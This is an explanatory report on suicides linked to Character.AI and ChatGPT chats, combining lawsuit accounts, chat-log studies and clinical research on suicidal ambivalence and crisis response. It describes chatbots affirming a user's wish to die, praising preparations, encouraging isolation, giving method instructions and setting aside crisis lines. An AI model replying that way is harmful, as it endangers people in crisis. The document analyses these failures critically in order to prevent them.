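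Hero was convincing as a friend of Juliana's own age, and mostly kind. But a real friend who heard the same thing 55 times might have told an adult, which the chatbot could not do. The app at the time showed her no crisis line, although Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had for years shown helpline numbers to people who searched for or posted about suicide. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told the Post that Juliana "didn't need a pep talk" but immediate hospital care. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that chatbots seem to put empathy and a special relationship ahead of "the person staying alive".

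Juliana's mother, Montoya, says that between 10 and 20 chatbots besides Hero had sexually explicit conversations with Juliana, and that Juliana never started one. Police found the app open to a romantic conversation. Published accounts of Juliana's chats focus on Hero, so the claim about who started the other conversations rests mainly on Montoya's reading of the records.

The two cases differ most in what the characters wrote. The Daenerys character dismissed Sewell's hesitation at least once, while Hero consistently urged Juliana to live. But both teenagers disclosed suicidal thoughts more than once, and the software alerted nobody. Changing the character definition might have prevented some of the worst replies to Sewell, but it would have done little for Juliana, whose chatbot's definition was already good by most standards.

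### Dividing the responsibility

The creator of a character has the least control over what happens in a chat. Character.AI tells users that creators can never see conversations with their characters. Creators see only how many people have used a character, so whoever wrote Hero could not have noticed that a girl was in danger. But creators are responsible for the responses they invite with their text. Lee and Joseph found a group of greetings in which someone catches the user self-harming and comforts them. Anyone who writes such a scene can expect some users with real injuries to respond to it. A creator who presents a chatbot as a licensed therapist is making a false claim. Sewell used such a chatbot, which had taken part in at least 27.4 million chats by August 2024.

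Users are responsible for choosing the story and for what they write in it. When a healthy adult wants a tragic romance, the user may bear most of the responsibility. Sewell bears much less, because he was 14 and his therapist had diagnosed a mood disorder, and less still after he told the character that he wanted to die. His choices help to explain why the replies were loving, but not why nothing else happened when he disclosed a crisis.

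The developer of the model decides, through training, what a character playing a lover or a friend tends to say when the user mentions suicide. Character.AI was training its own model while both teenagers were using the service. After an August 2024 deal in which Google licensed its technology and hired its founders, Character.AI began adapting models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama, according to Garcia's complaint. Some of a character's habits then come from a company that has no contact with the user. Google says it never helped design or manage Character.AI's models. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had deliberately made its chatbots mirror and validate children's emotions (Garcia, 2025). Whether training on engagement has that effect is a separate question.

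The platform chooses which characters to recommend, which users to admit and when to interrupt a conversation. Only the platform can see the persona, the user's stated age and the whole conversation together. It therefore has the most responsibility for a missed crisis, even when it contributed least to the story. Character.AI was both platform and developer in these two cases, so it cannot shift responsibility to a separate company in either role.

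In public, the company has emphasised control over what creators make. It told Fortune (2025) that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, that it had removed the ones the magazine flagged, and that it kept adding to a blocklist to stop users creating similar ones. These measures work when a character's name or greeting is itself the problem. But a moderator has no reason to object to a queen from a television series or a cheerful boy from a video game until somebody in distress starts talking to the character. Lee and Joseph argue, in the company's favour, that a platform can easily put a warning on a greeting but cannot easily control the conversation that follows.

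### Creative freedom and adult users

Most of what people make on Character.AI has nothing to do with suicide. Lee and Joseph judge the large majority of it to be fairly benign fan fiction of a kind other sites have hosted for years. At least a quarter of the characters they analysed come from an existing fictional world or a celebrity fandom. Other characters' greetings let users rehearse coming out as transgender, or imagine a partner comforting them through an autistic meltdown. The difficult boyfriends and arranged marriages that recur across the site closely resemble those in published romance novels, and nobody expects those novels to interrupt the story with a health warning.

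Adults have a fair claim to this material, including the darker parts. A writer may want a character to grieve convincingly, and a person who has survived a suicide attempt may find it easiest to revisit the experience through fiction. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, gave the example of using a chatbot that acts suicidal to train a therapist. A model that drops its role whenever death comes up is less useful to all of these people. Users told 404 Media in 2024 that their characters had become worse and needed far more effort to produce a meaningful storyline. Carolina News & Reporter describes how some users who find the filters too strict have moved to sites aimed at adults, so heavy-handed safeguards can also send people to places with weaker ones.

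These are good reasons to let a character talk about death within a story, but they do little to justify leaving a user alone after the user has disclosed a real intention to die. Most novelists would not regard that disclosure as part of the fiction. Adults need help too, because they can also have crises in the middle of a role-play. A system can allow fiction about death and still ask whether the user is speaking for themselves, then show a crisis line if the answer is yes or unclear. This would interrupt some adults by mistake, but a notice they can dismiss keeps the disruption small.

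A company can, however, restrict romance for a 14-year-old without taking it away from anyone else. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Juliana's case fits the last proposal well, since a crisis notice is such a safeguard. Her case is less encouraging about parental controls. Although her parents charged devices in the hallway at night and checked her apps, her mother had associated Character.AI with Disney and anime.

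### The settlements and the limits on minors

Character.AI and Google settled before a jury could consider any of this. The agreement in principle that Nolan reported in January 2026 covered Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies have not disclosed the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. A settlement can reflect the cost and publicity of a trial as much as its likely result, so this one is weak evidence of who was right. The settlement also meant no trial would examine the original versions of Sewell's edited replies.

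By then the company had changed how it treated minors. Around July 2024 its app's rating in Apple's store rose from 12+ to 17+, and the crisis notice followed in October. A year later it announced a ban on open-ended chats with characters for under-18s, which took effect in November 2025, and a system for sorting users by age. The ban went well beyond changing the filters, because it removed the kind of chat in which both Sewell and Juliana had confided. Whatever the company admitted in court, it conceded in practice that it could not make these chats safe enough for teenagers.

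The ban relied on an age check, and in December 2025 CBS News found it easy to reach the adult version by giving a false age. When its reporters wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could dismiss it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while still expressing distress. Lawyers for the families worried that teenagers who depended on a character would suffer if they lost it overnight. Sewell died five days after losing his phone, and a 14-year-old from New York attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app, according to her family's lawsuit. Neither case proves that losing access was the cause, but both are reasons to pair a cut-off with human support.

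Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. In its complaint, Kentucky also objects to Stories, a newer feature in which under-18s choose scenarios for characters to act out instead of having open-ended conversations with them.

Character.AI was bankrupt by October 24, 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. According to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a $10 million bid covers the app and its users' stored conversations, on condition that the conversations can be transferred without users' renewed consent. The buyer would therefore also acquire what teenagers told their characters in confidence. The ban on open-ended chats for minors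 began as company policy, so a new owner could revise it unless a law, a court or a settlement term prevents this.

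## Which side led the conversation in other ChatGPT deaths

In the quoted chats, Adam Raine usually raised suicide himself, and the harm his parents allege is mostly in ChatGPT's replies. Five other deaths help show whether that is typical. Business Wire (2025) lists three from suits filed on November 6, 2025: Zane Shamblin of Texas, Amaurie Lacey of Georgia and Joshua Enneking of Florida. The mother of Alice Carrier, a Canadian, sued in June 2026, and lawyers for Mathias Habib's family announced their suit in October 2026. All five suits are against OpenAI in California state courts.

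In the table, (C) marks a point that is supported only by a complaint or statements by the family or its lawyers. "Unknown" means the published accounts discussed below do not establish the point either way.

| Question | Shamblin | Lacey | Enneking | Carrier | Habib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 23 | 17 | 26, or 32 in one passage | 24 | 15 |
| Known history | Depression and isolation (C) | Unknown; suit blames ChatGPT for depression (C) | Unknown | Borderline personality disorder (C) | None (C) |
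| Who first raised suicide? | He stated his intent in the last chat; earlier chats unknown | Unknown | Unknown | She did, in March 2024 (C) | Unknown; ChatGPT introduced bleak themes (C) |
| Who first raised means? | Unknown | Unknown; ChatGPT gave instructions (C) | Unknown | She did, in April 2025 (C) | Unknown |
| Did the user resist or evade safeguards? | Unknown; he asked whether one was real | Unknown | Unknown | She openly rejected crisis lines (C) | Unknown |
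| What did ChatGPT volunteer? | Repeated questions about whether he was ready (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Criticism of her partner and offers to keep talking (C) | Bleak philosophy (C) |
| What did OpenAI answer? | "Incredibly heartbreaking"; reviewing the filings | Same statement | Same statement | Heartbreaking; that version is gone and replies have improved | Unknown |

### Alice Carrier rejected crisis lines openly

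Alice's case has the fullest public account of which side raised each subject. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes her as a web developer in Montreal with borderline personality disorder, a condition that makes emotions hard to regulate. She began using ChatGPT for computer problems in November 2023. In March 2024 she asked it how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan, and when she wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to get help right away. In January 2025, after a breakup, she wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, and ChatGPT again encouraged her to seek human contact.

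These early exchanges count against the idea that a user who keeps bringing up suicide will inevitably get harmful replies. The complaint says the replies worsened because OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, but the dates only partly support this. Alice asked about suicide methods on April 17, 2025, a few days before the update that OpenAI soon withdrew as "overly agreeable", and the worst replies quoted come from June and July, after the withdrawal. Her mother's lawyers respond that further updates, including better memory, followed through July. But by then Alice had also told ChatGPT a lot about her loneliness and relationships, and that history could have changed its replies without any update.

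On June 1 she wrote that she was considering ways to kill herself. ChatGPT told her that she needed someone to sit with her until it passed, and added, "Let me be that person." A month later she told ChatGPT that she had wanted to attempt suicide the day before.

ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, and she answered that such lines only call the police or hang up. ChatGPT then replied that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her, and continued, "So I'm not going to push that. Not tonight."

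This is the clearest example in the five cases of a user steering ChatGPT away from a safeguard. It was hardly a workaround, because she hid nothing and gave no false purpose. She stated an objection that many people in crisis might share. ChatGPT accepted her experience and offered to keep talking with her, whereas a counsellor could have accepted it and then asked which friend or doctor she would be willing to call.

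ChatGPT's replies were still mixed. It wrote that it would not help her die, and on the evening of July 1 it again gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone. But when she wrote that death was the only way to stop the pain, it answered that in her position it would probably feel the same, which affirmed her conclusion as well as her pain.

The complaint's opening gives "I'm with you" as ChatGPT's last words to Alice, which sounds like ChatGPT keeping her company as she died. A longer quotation later in the complaint shows that the words followed a list of ways she might answer her partner, such as replying sharply or staying silent. The other replies quoted from that last conversation, on July 2, are also about the partner. ChatGPT suggested that the partner might be seeing someone else, although the complaint says the partner was with her family. That day Alice told a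 friend who was on her way over not to come, to spare her the trouble of taking a taxi. Alice died by suicide hours later.

If the quotations are representative, ChatGPT led Alice to a harsher view of someone she depended on, but not to the subject of suicide. As with Sewell Setzer's last exchange, a classifier without the earlier messages could have missed the danger, but OpenAI's systems had Alice's earlier messages. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her mother's claim that Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times without OpenAI's systems ending a conversation or sending one to a human reviewer. In its statement to the press, OpenAI did not accuse Alice of misuse. It said that the version she used was no longer available and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses.

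### Zane Shamblin and the questions ChatGPT asked

Zane Shamblin, a recent graduate of Texas A&M University, started using ChatGPT for homework. PolitiFact reports that his family told the court his chats about recipes and coursework became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He died by suicide on July 25, 2025.

His parents say he had struggled with depression and isolation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025). Their complaint, as summarised in the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from people, and that the resulting dependency led to severe depression. Both accounts can be true if an existing depression grew worse, but the order matters because the crisis may have already been under way when ChatGPT became involved.

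In June, after he had not left his apartment for several days, his parents sent the police to check on him. When he asked ChatGPT how to respond to their worried texts, it told him, "You don't owe them immediacy," and praised him for keeping his phone on silent, according to CNN's reporting, relayed by Deseret News (2025). ChatGPT could have answered his open question by drafting a short, reassuring text, so the direction came from ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family*, Landymore describes a similar reply about the man's mother's birthday, in which ChatGPT told him that a date on a calendar did not oblige him to be present.

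On his last night, Shamblin told ChatGPT plainly that he intended to die. CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of messages and found that ChatGPT offered a crisis number only after four and a half hours. According to the complaint, ChatGPT praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. The family's lawyers also say it repeatedly asked this on Tech Justice Law's case page, *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

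Those questions are the strongest evidence that ChatGPT led the conversation with Shamblin. A crisis counsellor also asks about intent, but ChatGPT allegedly praised his preparations as it asked. If the transcript supports the complaint, ChatGPT kept returning Shamblin to a plan he had brought to the conversation, so who first raised the subject is weak evidence of who steered the next four hours.

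At one point he received a message saying that a human would take over. When he asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, it replied that it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically" when a conversation gets heavy. Somebody trying to get around a safeguard has little reason to ask whether it works. He may have been hoping that a person would take over, or worrying that one would.

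### Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking

The public accounts of Amaurie Lacey's death on June 2, 2025, leave out the information that a steering defence would most depend on. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* says that ChatGPT drew him away from other people and activities over several weeks and then gave him explicit instructions for a suicide method. Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, quotes the lawsuit as saying that ChatGPT "counseled him" on this.

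Neither account shows who first mentioned suicide, whether Amaurie asked for the information directly, or whether he gave another reason for wanting it. As in the Raine case, a harmless stated reason would help OpenAI much less if he had already said he wanted to die. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the situations in the seven suits filed that day were "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings.

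Even less is public about Joshua Enneking's conversations. In a memorandum published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers give his age as 32 in one place and 26, the age in their press release, in another. They attribute his death to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", but they use the same words for Raine, Shamblin and Lacey, so readers learn little from it about Enneking himself. His case therefore doesn't show whether he or ChatGPT led the conversations.

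### Mathias Habib and the claim that ChatGPT began it

It would be hardest to argue that the user steered the conversation in the case of Mathias Habib, as his family describes it. Tech Justice Law describes him as a healthy 15-year-old at the top of his class who liked hiking, painting and making films. He had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The lawyers say that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was hopeless and death was a release from it. If they can prove this, ChatGPT was not responding to an existing crisis or following a request from him.

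Much depends on the word "unprompted", because Mathias may have raised philosophy without asking for anything bleak. One of the lawyers says that he had a "genuine desire to better himself", and his father says that he wanted to live a good life. A teenager who asks how to live well may get a reply about Stoicism or Buddhism, both of which discuss suffering at length. It would then matter less who mentioned suffering first than whether ChatGPT offered other views, responded to changes in his mood, or kept elaborating the darkest view.

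The missing history is also weaker evidence than it seems, because teenagers can hide suicidal thoughts from their families. Adam Raine wrote to ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his first attempt. The police found no other cause, but one could still have existed. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months. Having so few would make it easier to find where the subject changed, but it fits less well with the lawyers' general claim that ChatGPT harms people by making them dependent on it.

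### What whole chat logs show

Lawyers choose the excerpts in a complaint, so studies of complete logs are a better guide to who usually leads. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

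The Stanford-led team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or discouraging self-harm. A language model then scored how well each code fit each message, using the three previous messages as context. In a check of 560 message labels, the model's label matched the human raters' majority label 77.9 percent of the time. Because suicidal messages were sensitive, two researchers read all 81 that the model had flagged and confirmed 69.

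| What the chatbot did after a user expressed suicidal thoughts | Share of the 69 cases |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

The categories overlap, since a chatbot can acknowledge pain and also suggest a helpline. The last row amounts to about seven cases, too few for a precise rate. In all 69 cases, the user had just expressed a suicidal thought, so the figures measure how chatbots respond to such thoughts and cannot show how often they introduce them. The researchers checked only messages that the model had flagged, so they would have missed any that used a euphemism it did not recognise.

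The study has more evidence about which side led when the subject was affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though people already attached to a chatbot would probably talk longer anyway.

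Mehta and colleagues, whose estimates of influence appear earlier, seem to have used nearly the same logs, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. They estimated that the chatbot's remaining effect on the user overtook the user's effect on the chatbot after about two turns. Users varied much more in how strongly they influenced the chatbot than in how strongly it influenced them, although 19 people are too few to be confident of this.

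The model also gives a rough idea of how often each side starts expressing delusions. Its baseline figures imply that, when no earlier delusional message is still having an effect, about 7 percent of the chatbot's messages to a typical participant would endorse a delusion, compared with about 5 percent of the participant's own messages. The margins of error overlap, and a user can invite a strange reply without writing anything delusional. Still, the estimate makes it plausible that a chatbot sometimes introduces a harmful theme, as Mathias's family alleges. It does not show that this happened to him, or that suicidal themes arise in the same way.

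In *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger study of ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

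About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

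The researchers examined summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality. Most often, the user sought validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented false information outright, and users seldom tested what it told them. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as they went on. The screening had already removed users who showed malicious intent, so this pattern does not depend on deliberate misuse.

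Alice Carrier's exchange about crisis lines followed the same sequence. She stated a belief, ChatGPT affirmed it, and the conversation continued. However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048 percent of conversations, which they regard as a likely minimum. They also studied Claude rather than ChatGPT, and they do not report separately on suicidal users, who may want something quite different from validation.

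## What a person in a suicidal crisis is asking for

Clinicians often describe a person in a suicidal crisis as wanting both to die and to live, with the strength of each wish shifting. They call this suicidal ambivalence. If they are right, a message asking a chatbot for help with dying expresses only part of what its writer wants, and a reply that grants the request strengthens the wish to die.

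### Two wishes at once

Edwin Shneidman, who co-founded the American Association of Suicidology, thought ambivalence was present in almost every suicide. *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* (Shneidman, 1980) illustrates this with a young woman, a composite of several patients. She came to his office with the means to end her life in her bag and told him she would use them that day. He refused to let her leave with them. She objected that in therapy she was supposed to be able to tell him anything, and he answered that he could not be her partner in this. She seemed angry for a moment, then relieved, and she handed them over.

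Shneidman thought she may have shown him what she carried either because she wanted him to take it away or because she was threatening him. He did not need to decide which, because leaving it with her would have been dangerous either way.

Young people who text a helpline describe the same conflict. One client quoted in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* wrote, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die." Another was scared and did not want to do it "deep down", but could see no other way out. Of the clinical evidence, these texts are probably the closest to what a chatbot receives. But people who contact a helpline are looking for help, so they may be more ambivalent than people who tell nobody.

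Many suicidal people also take the conflict online. Harris and McLean, in *The Internal Suicide Debate Hypothesis*, analysed 1,016 responses to an online survey. Nearly all respondents at risk of suicide had debated with themselves whether to live or die, and most had gone online to do it. An online survey over-represents people who use the internet this way, but they are the people most likely to confide in a chatbot.

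In 1977 Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck measured the wish to live and the wish to die separately in 106 patients hospitalised after a suicide attempt. Half had wanted both to live and to die at the time of the attempt. Those whose wish to die was stronger had shown more serious intent. In *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live* (2005), Brown and colleagues tested whether the difference between the two wishes could predict suicide.

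Their clinicians rated each wish as absent, weak, or moderate to strong. If these ratings count as 0, 1 and 2, the index is the wish to die minus the wish to live, and runs from −2 to 2. Suppose a clinician sees an invented patient, Nora, three times:

| Visit | Wish to die | Wish to live | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moderate to strong (2) | Moderate to strong (2) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| After a quarrel with her sister | Moderate to strong (2) | Weak (1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
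| After losing her job | Moderate to strong (2) | None (0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Nora's wish to die never changes, but she is in more danger because she loses her reasons to live. Anyone who listened only for statements about death would miss this. A person whose wishes to live and to die are equally strong scores 0 on the index, but so does a person with no strong feelings either way, because the index measures which wish is stronger rather than how torn someone is.

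The study covered 5,814 psychiatric outpatients in Pennsylvania, half of whom the researchers followed for at least ten years. In all, 44 patients died by suicide. Patients who scored 2 on the index died by suicide at 6.51 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.89 to 14.64). The index still predicted suicide after the researchers allowed for earlier attempts, depression, unemployment and other known risks.

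The rating is much less useful for predicting what one patient will do. Only 0.8 percent of the group died by suicide, so even at six or seven times the usual rate, roughly 95 percent of the highest scorers would not have died by suicide. The clinicians also rated each patient only once, and the patients who died by suicide did so about four years later on average. A single rating can identify a person at higher risk, but it cannot predict how that person will feel on a particular night.

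### How quickly intent changes

Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, tracked suicidal thoughts through the day. They recruited 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, mostly young women, from Reddit forums on self-harm and related subjects. For 28 days, a phone app prompted them four times a day to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. A second group of 36 psychiatric inpatients answered similar prompts during their stay.

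In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least one standard deviation from the rating a few hours earlier. All the inpatients and 94 percent of the first group had at least one change that large. Hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden tended to accompany suicidal thoughts but did little to predict how those thoughts would change next. Participants answered only about two and a half prompts a day on average, and they may have skipped prompts at some of their worst moments.

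Later work has reached similar conclusions. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind and concluded that suicidal thoughts can change substantially over short periods. *Bayesian Prediction of Self-Perceived Suicide Risk* (2026) describes risk as varying over days, hours or even minutes, and recommends more frequent monitoring between therapy sessions. A person could therefore be in quite different states at the start and end of an evening-long chatbot conversation, and an answer that seemed safe at the start may not be safe when they reread it.

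The time between thought and action can be even shorter. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6 percent said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74.4 percent said the same of the time between their decision and the attempt.

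The researchers asked only about the latest crisis, and two thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before, so these figures do not mean that half of all suicide attempts come from nowhere. *Suicide in Italy*, a review by forensic researchers, describes suicide as "the culmination of a long and gradual suicidal process", which is compatible with a person deciding in minutes after years of suicidal thoughts. According to ScienceAlert, another research team found two clusters among people who had recently attempted suicide, with some having thought about it for less than five minutes and others for more than three hours.

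Studies like these can interview only survivors, who may not be typical of people who die. In the Innsbruck study, patients who had deliberated for more than ten minutes showed higher suicidal intent. *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means* reports that patients with schizophrenia made more dangerous attempts if their suicidal thoughts had begun before the day of the attempt. If people who deliberate for longer are more likely to die, interviews with survivors will overstate how often the decision is sudden.

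Richard Seiden's 1978 follow-up of people whom others had stopped during a suicide attempt found that most did not later die by suicide, though they may have been more hesitant or more visible than others who attempt it. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* cites a common estimate that 10 to 15 percent of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it, and deaths were still accumulating at the end of its own 37-year follow-up. Most people who get through a crisis will not die by suicide, which is a strong reason to help them get through it, but many will need care long afterwards.

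### What trained responders do

A trained responder starts by asking directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Deisenhammer's team advise asking once too often rather than once too seldom. Kivelä and colleagues found no evidence that answering questions about suicide day after day in the monitoring studies systematically worsened participants' mood or suicidal thoughts, although many people fear that asking might plant the idea. Those participants had agreed to the questions, and many were already at high risk, so the finding may not apply to a stranger who is asked without warning. It is more relevant to a chatbot user who has already mentioned wanting to die.

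The responder also asks about the pain. A review of Shneidman's book *The Suicidal Mind* reports that he considered "Where do you hurt?" the most important question for assessing a suicidal person. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, advise therapists to explore with empathy the person's reasons for dying, while bringing their attention back to their reasons for living.

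Empathy with a reason for dying can sound like agreement with it. Suppose someone says they are exhausted, their family would be better off without them, and they have decided to die this weekend. A responder can fully affirm the exhaustion. The responder can also accept that the person feels like a burden, while doubting that the family would agree. The responder should not affirm, praise or help improve the decision to die.

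A kind reply most easily goes wrong by agreeing with the person's belief about their family. Agreeing can feel like taking the person seriously, but it gives them another reason to die. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it affirmed Alice Carrier's conclusion about death. A responder can say that the pain sounds unbearable and still treat the conclusion as open to question.

Shneidman treated a pregnant patient who was ashamed and convinced that death was her only way out. He used a sheet of paper to list other possibilities, such as talking to the baby's father or involving her parents, and she rejected each one. He also listed suicide, but told her that there was no need for it that day. When she ranked the options, suicide came third, and he judged that the danger had started to fall within 15 minutes. She then phoned the father, who had not known about the pregnancy.

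He had not told her that her feelings were wrong, or argued about whether suicide was ever justified. By his account, a suicidal person's thinking narrows until there seem to be only two possibilities, an impossible solution or death. A third possibility, even a poor one, helps because it gives the person something else to do.

Responders also put distance between the person and the means of suicide. Teismann and colleagues call access to means arguably the most important factor in the move from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. They count both knowledge and physical availability as risks, so information can be a form of access. They add that a small interruption, such as a phone call or a word from a passer-by, can end a crisis that might otherwise have led to an attempt.

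Finally, they bring in somebody else. Shneidman wrote that a therapist should not keep a patient's suicidal plan as a secret between "two collusive partners", and recommended telling others that the person was in trouble. But the therapist first had to find out whether a spouse or parent supported the patient's wish to live or was making matters worse. Similarly, if a user's complaints suggest that one relative is unsafe to talk to, a chatbot can ask who else there is instead of offering itself as the alternative.

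#### Evidence for safety planning

A safety plan puts several of these steps in writing for the next crisis. It lists ways of coping, people to contact, and ways to keep the means of suicide out of reach. Psychiatric News (2018) describes a study in which Barbara Stanley and colleagues tested such plans with 1,640 adults who had come to one of nine US veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis but did not need to be admitted. Five departments gave patients a plan and follow-up calls, and four provided their usual care. The patients who received plans and calls showed less suicidal behaviour afterwards and used mental health services more.

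NEJM Journal Watch reports that the two groups numbered 1,186 and 454, with an average of 3.7 calls. The researchers picked the comparison departments retrospectively, so other differences between the hospitals could account for part of the result. A separate trial of nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals combined screening, safety planning and phone calls (Brown University, 2017). The relative risk of a new attempt fell by 20 percent, and the total number of attempts fell by 30 percent.

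Two studies with similar results make a fairly good case for combining a safety plan with follow-up calls, but neither can separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. A chatbot that helped someone fill in a plan would offer only half of what the researchers tested. The researchers quoted by Psychiatric News (2024) think safety planning may help most when the crisis is new.

Clinicians once relied more on "no-suicide contracts", in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide. Stanley told HCPLive that only the patient gives anything in such a contract, and that patients think it mainly makes the clinician feel better. The promise Sewell Setzer made to his Daenerys character had the same weakness, because it committed him to staying alive but gave him no plan for when that became difficult.

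### Hints, requests for information and requests for permission

Some people hint that they want to die and hope somebody will notice. In the Innsbruck study, 63 of the 82 patients had been in contact with someone between their first suicidal thought and the attempt, usually a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen of them said they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. The patients were judging their own hints, which may have been much less obvious to the other person. The study also leaves out people whose hints prevented an attempt, so it probably makes hinting look less effective than it is.

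A hint could be a joke about not being around next year or a remark about giving away a pet. The right response is to ask what the person means. If they are suicidal, the responder can help them say so plainly in a message to somebody who can come over. Adam Raine had already told ChatGPT plainly that he wanted to be stopped, so the remaining step was to get that message to a person.

Requests for information are harder, because most people who ask about suicide have ordinary reasons. A student may be writing an essay, and a mother may be frightened for her son. General information about warning signs, treatment or helping a friend is useful to all of them, including someone who asks about a "friend" but means themselves. Information about methods is different. If Teismann and colleagues are right that knowledge is part of access, withholding it restricts access, as Shneidman did when he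 refused to let his patient leave with what she had brought.

Refusing is not enough, though, because the person still has whatever problem made them ask and may now also feel ashamed of asking. A trained responder would decline, ask whether the person is thinking of killing themselves, and keep talking with them about their answer. As in role-play, asking means the responder doesn't have to guess the motive.

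Other users ask for permission, directly or indirectly. They may ask whether their children would forgive them, whether they have suffered enough, or whether suicide would be selfish. A person who has no doubts has little reason to ask, so the question is some evidence that they are still undecided. But they may hope the answer will quiet their doubts. Teismann and colleagues note that people do not always resolve their ambivalence before an attempt, and that some seem to push it aside. An approving reply could help a user push it aside.

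A responder can refuse permission without lecturing. They can say that they don't want the person to die, acknowledge how much pain lies behind the question, and ask what has kept the person alive until now. Someone who asks whether their children would forgive them has already named one possible reason to live, and a responder who answers only the question about forgiveness would miss it.

### Where the clinical account is weakest

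Some people plan their suicide for months and show little sign of wavering. In Shneidman's classification, as summarised in a Macmillan textbook, mixed feelings at the moment of the attempt define one type, the "death darer". Other types include people who believe they are already dying and are only hastening the process. Suicidal thoughts can also persist. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues write in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (2023) that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later. In one study cited by Teismann and colleagues, which collected ten ratings a day for a week, changes within each person accounted for 36 percent of the variation in active suicidal thoughts. Differences between people accounted for the rest, so some were consistently worse than others.

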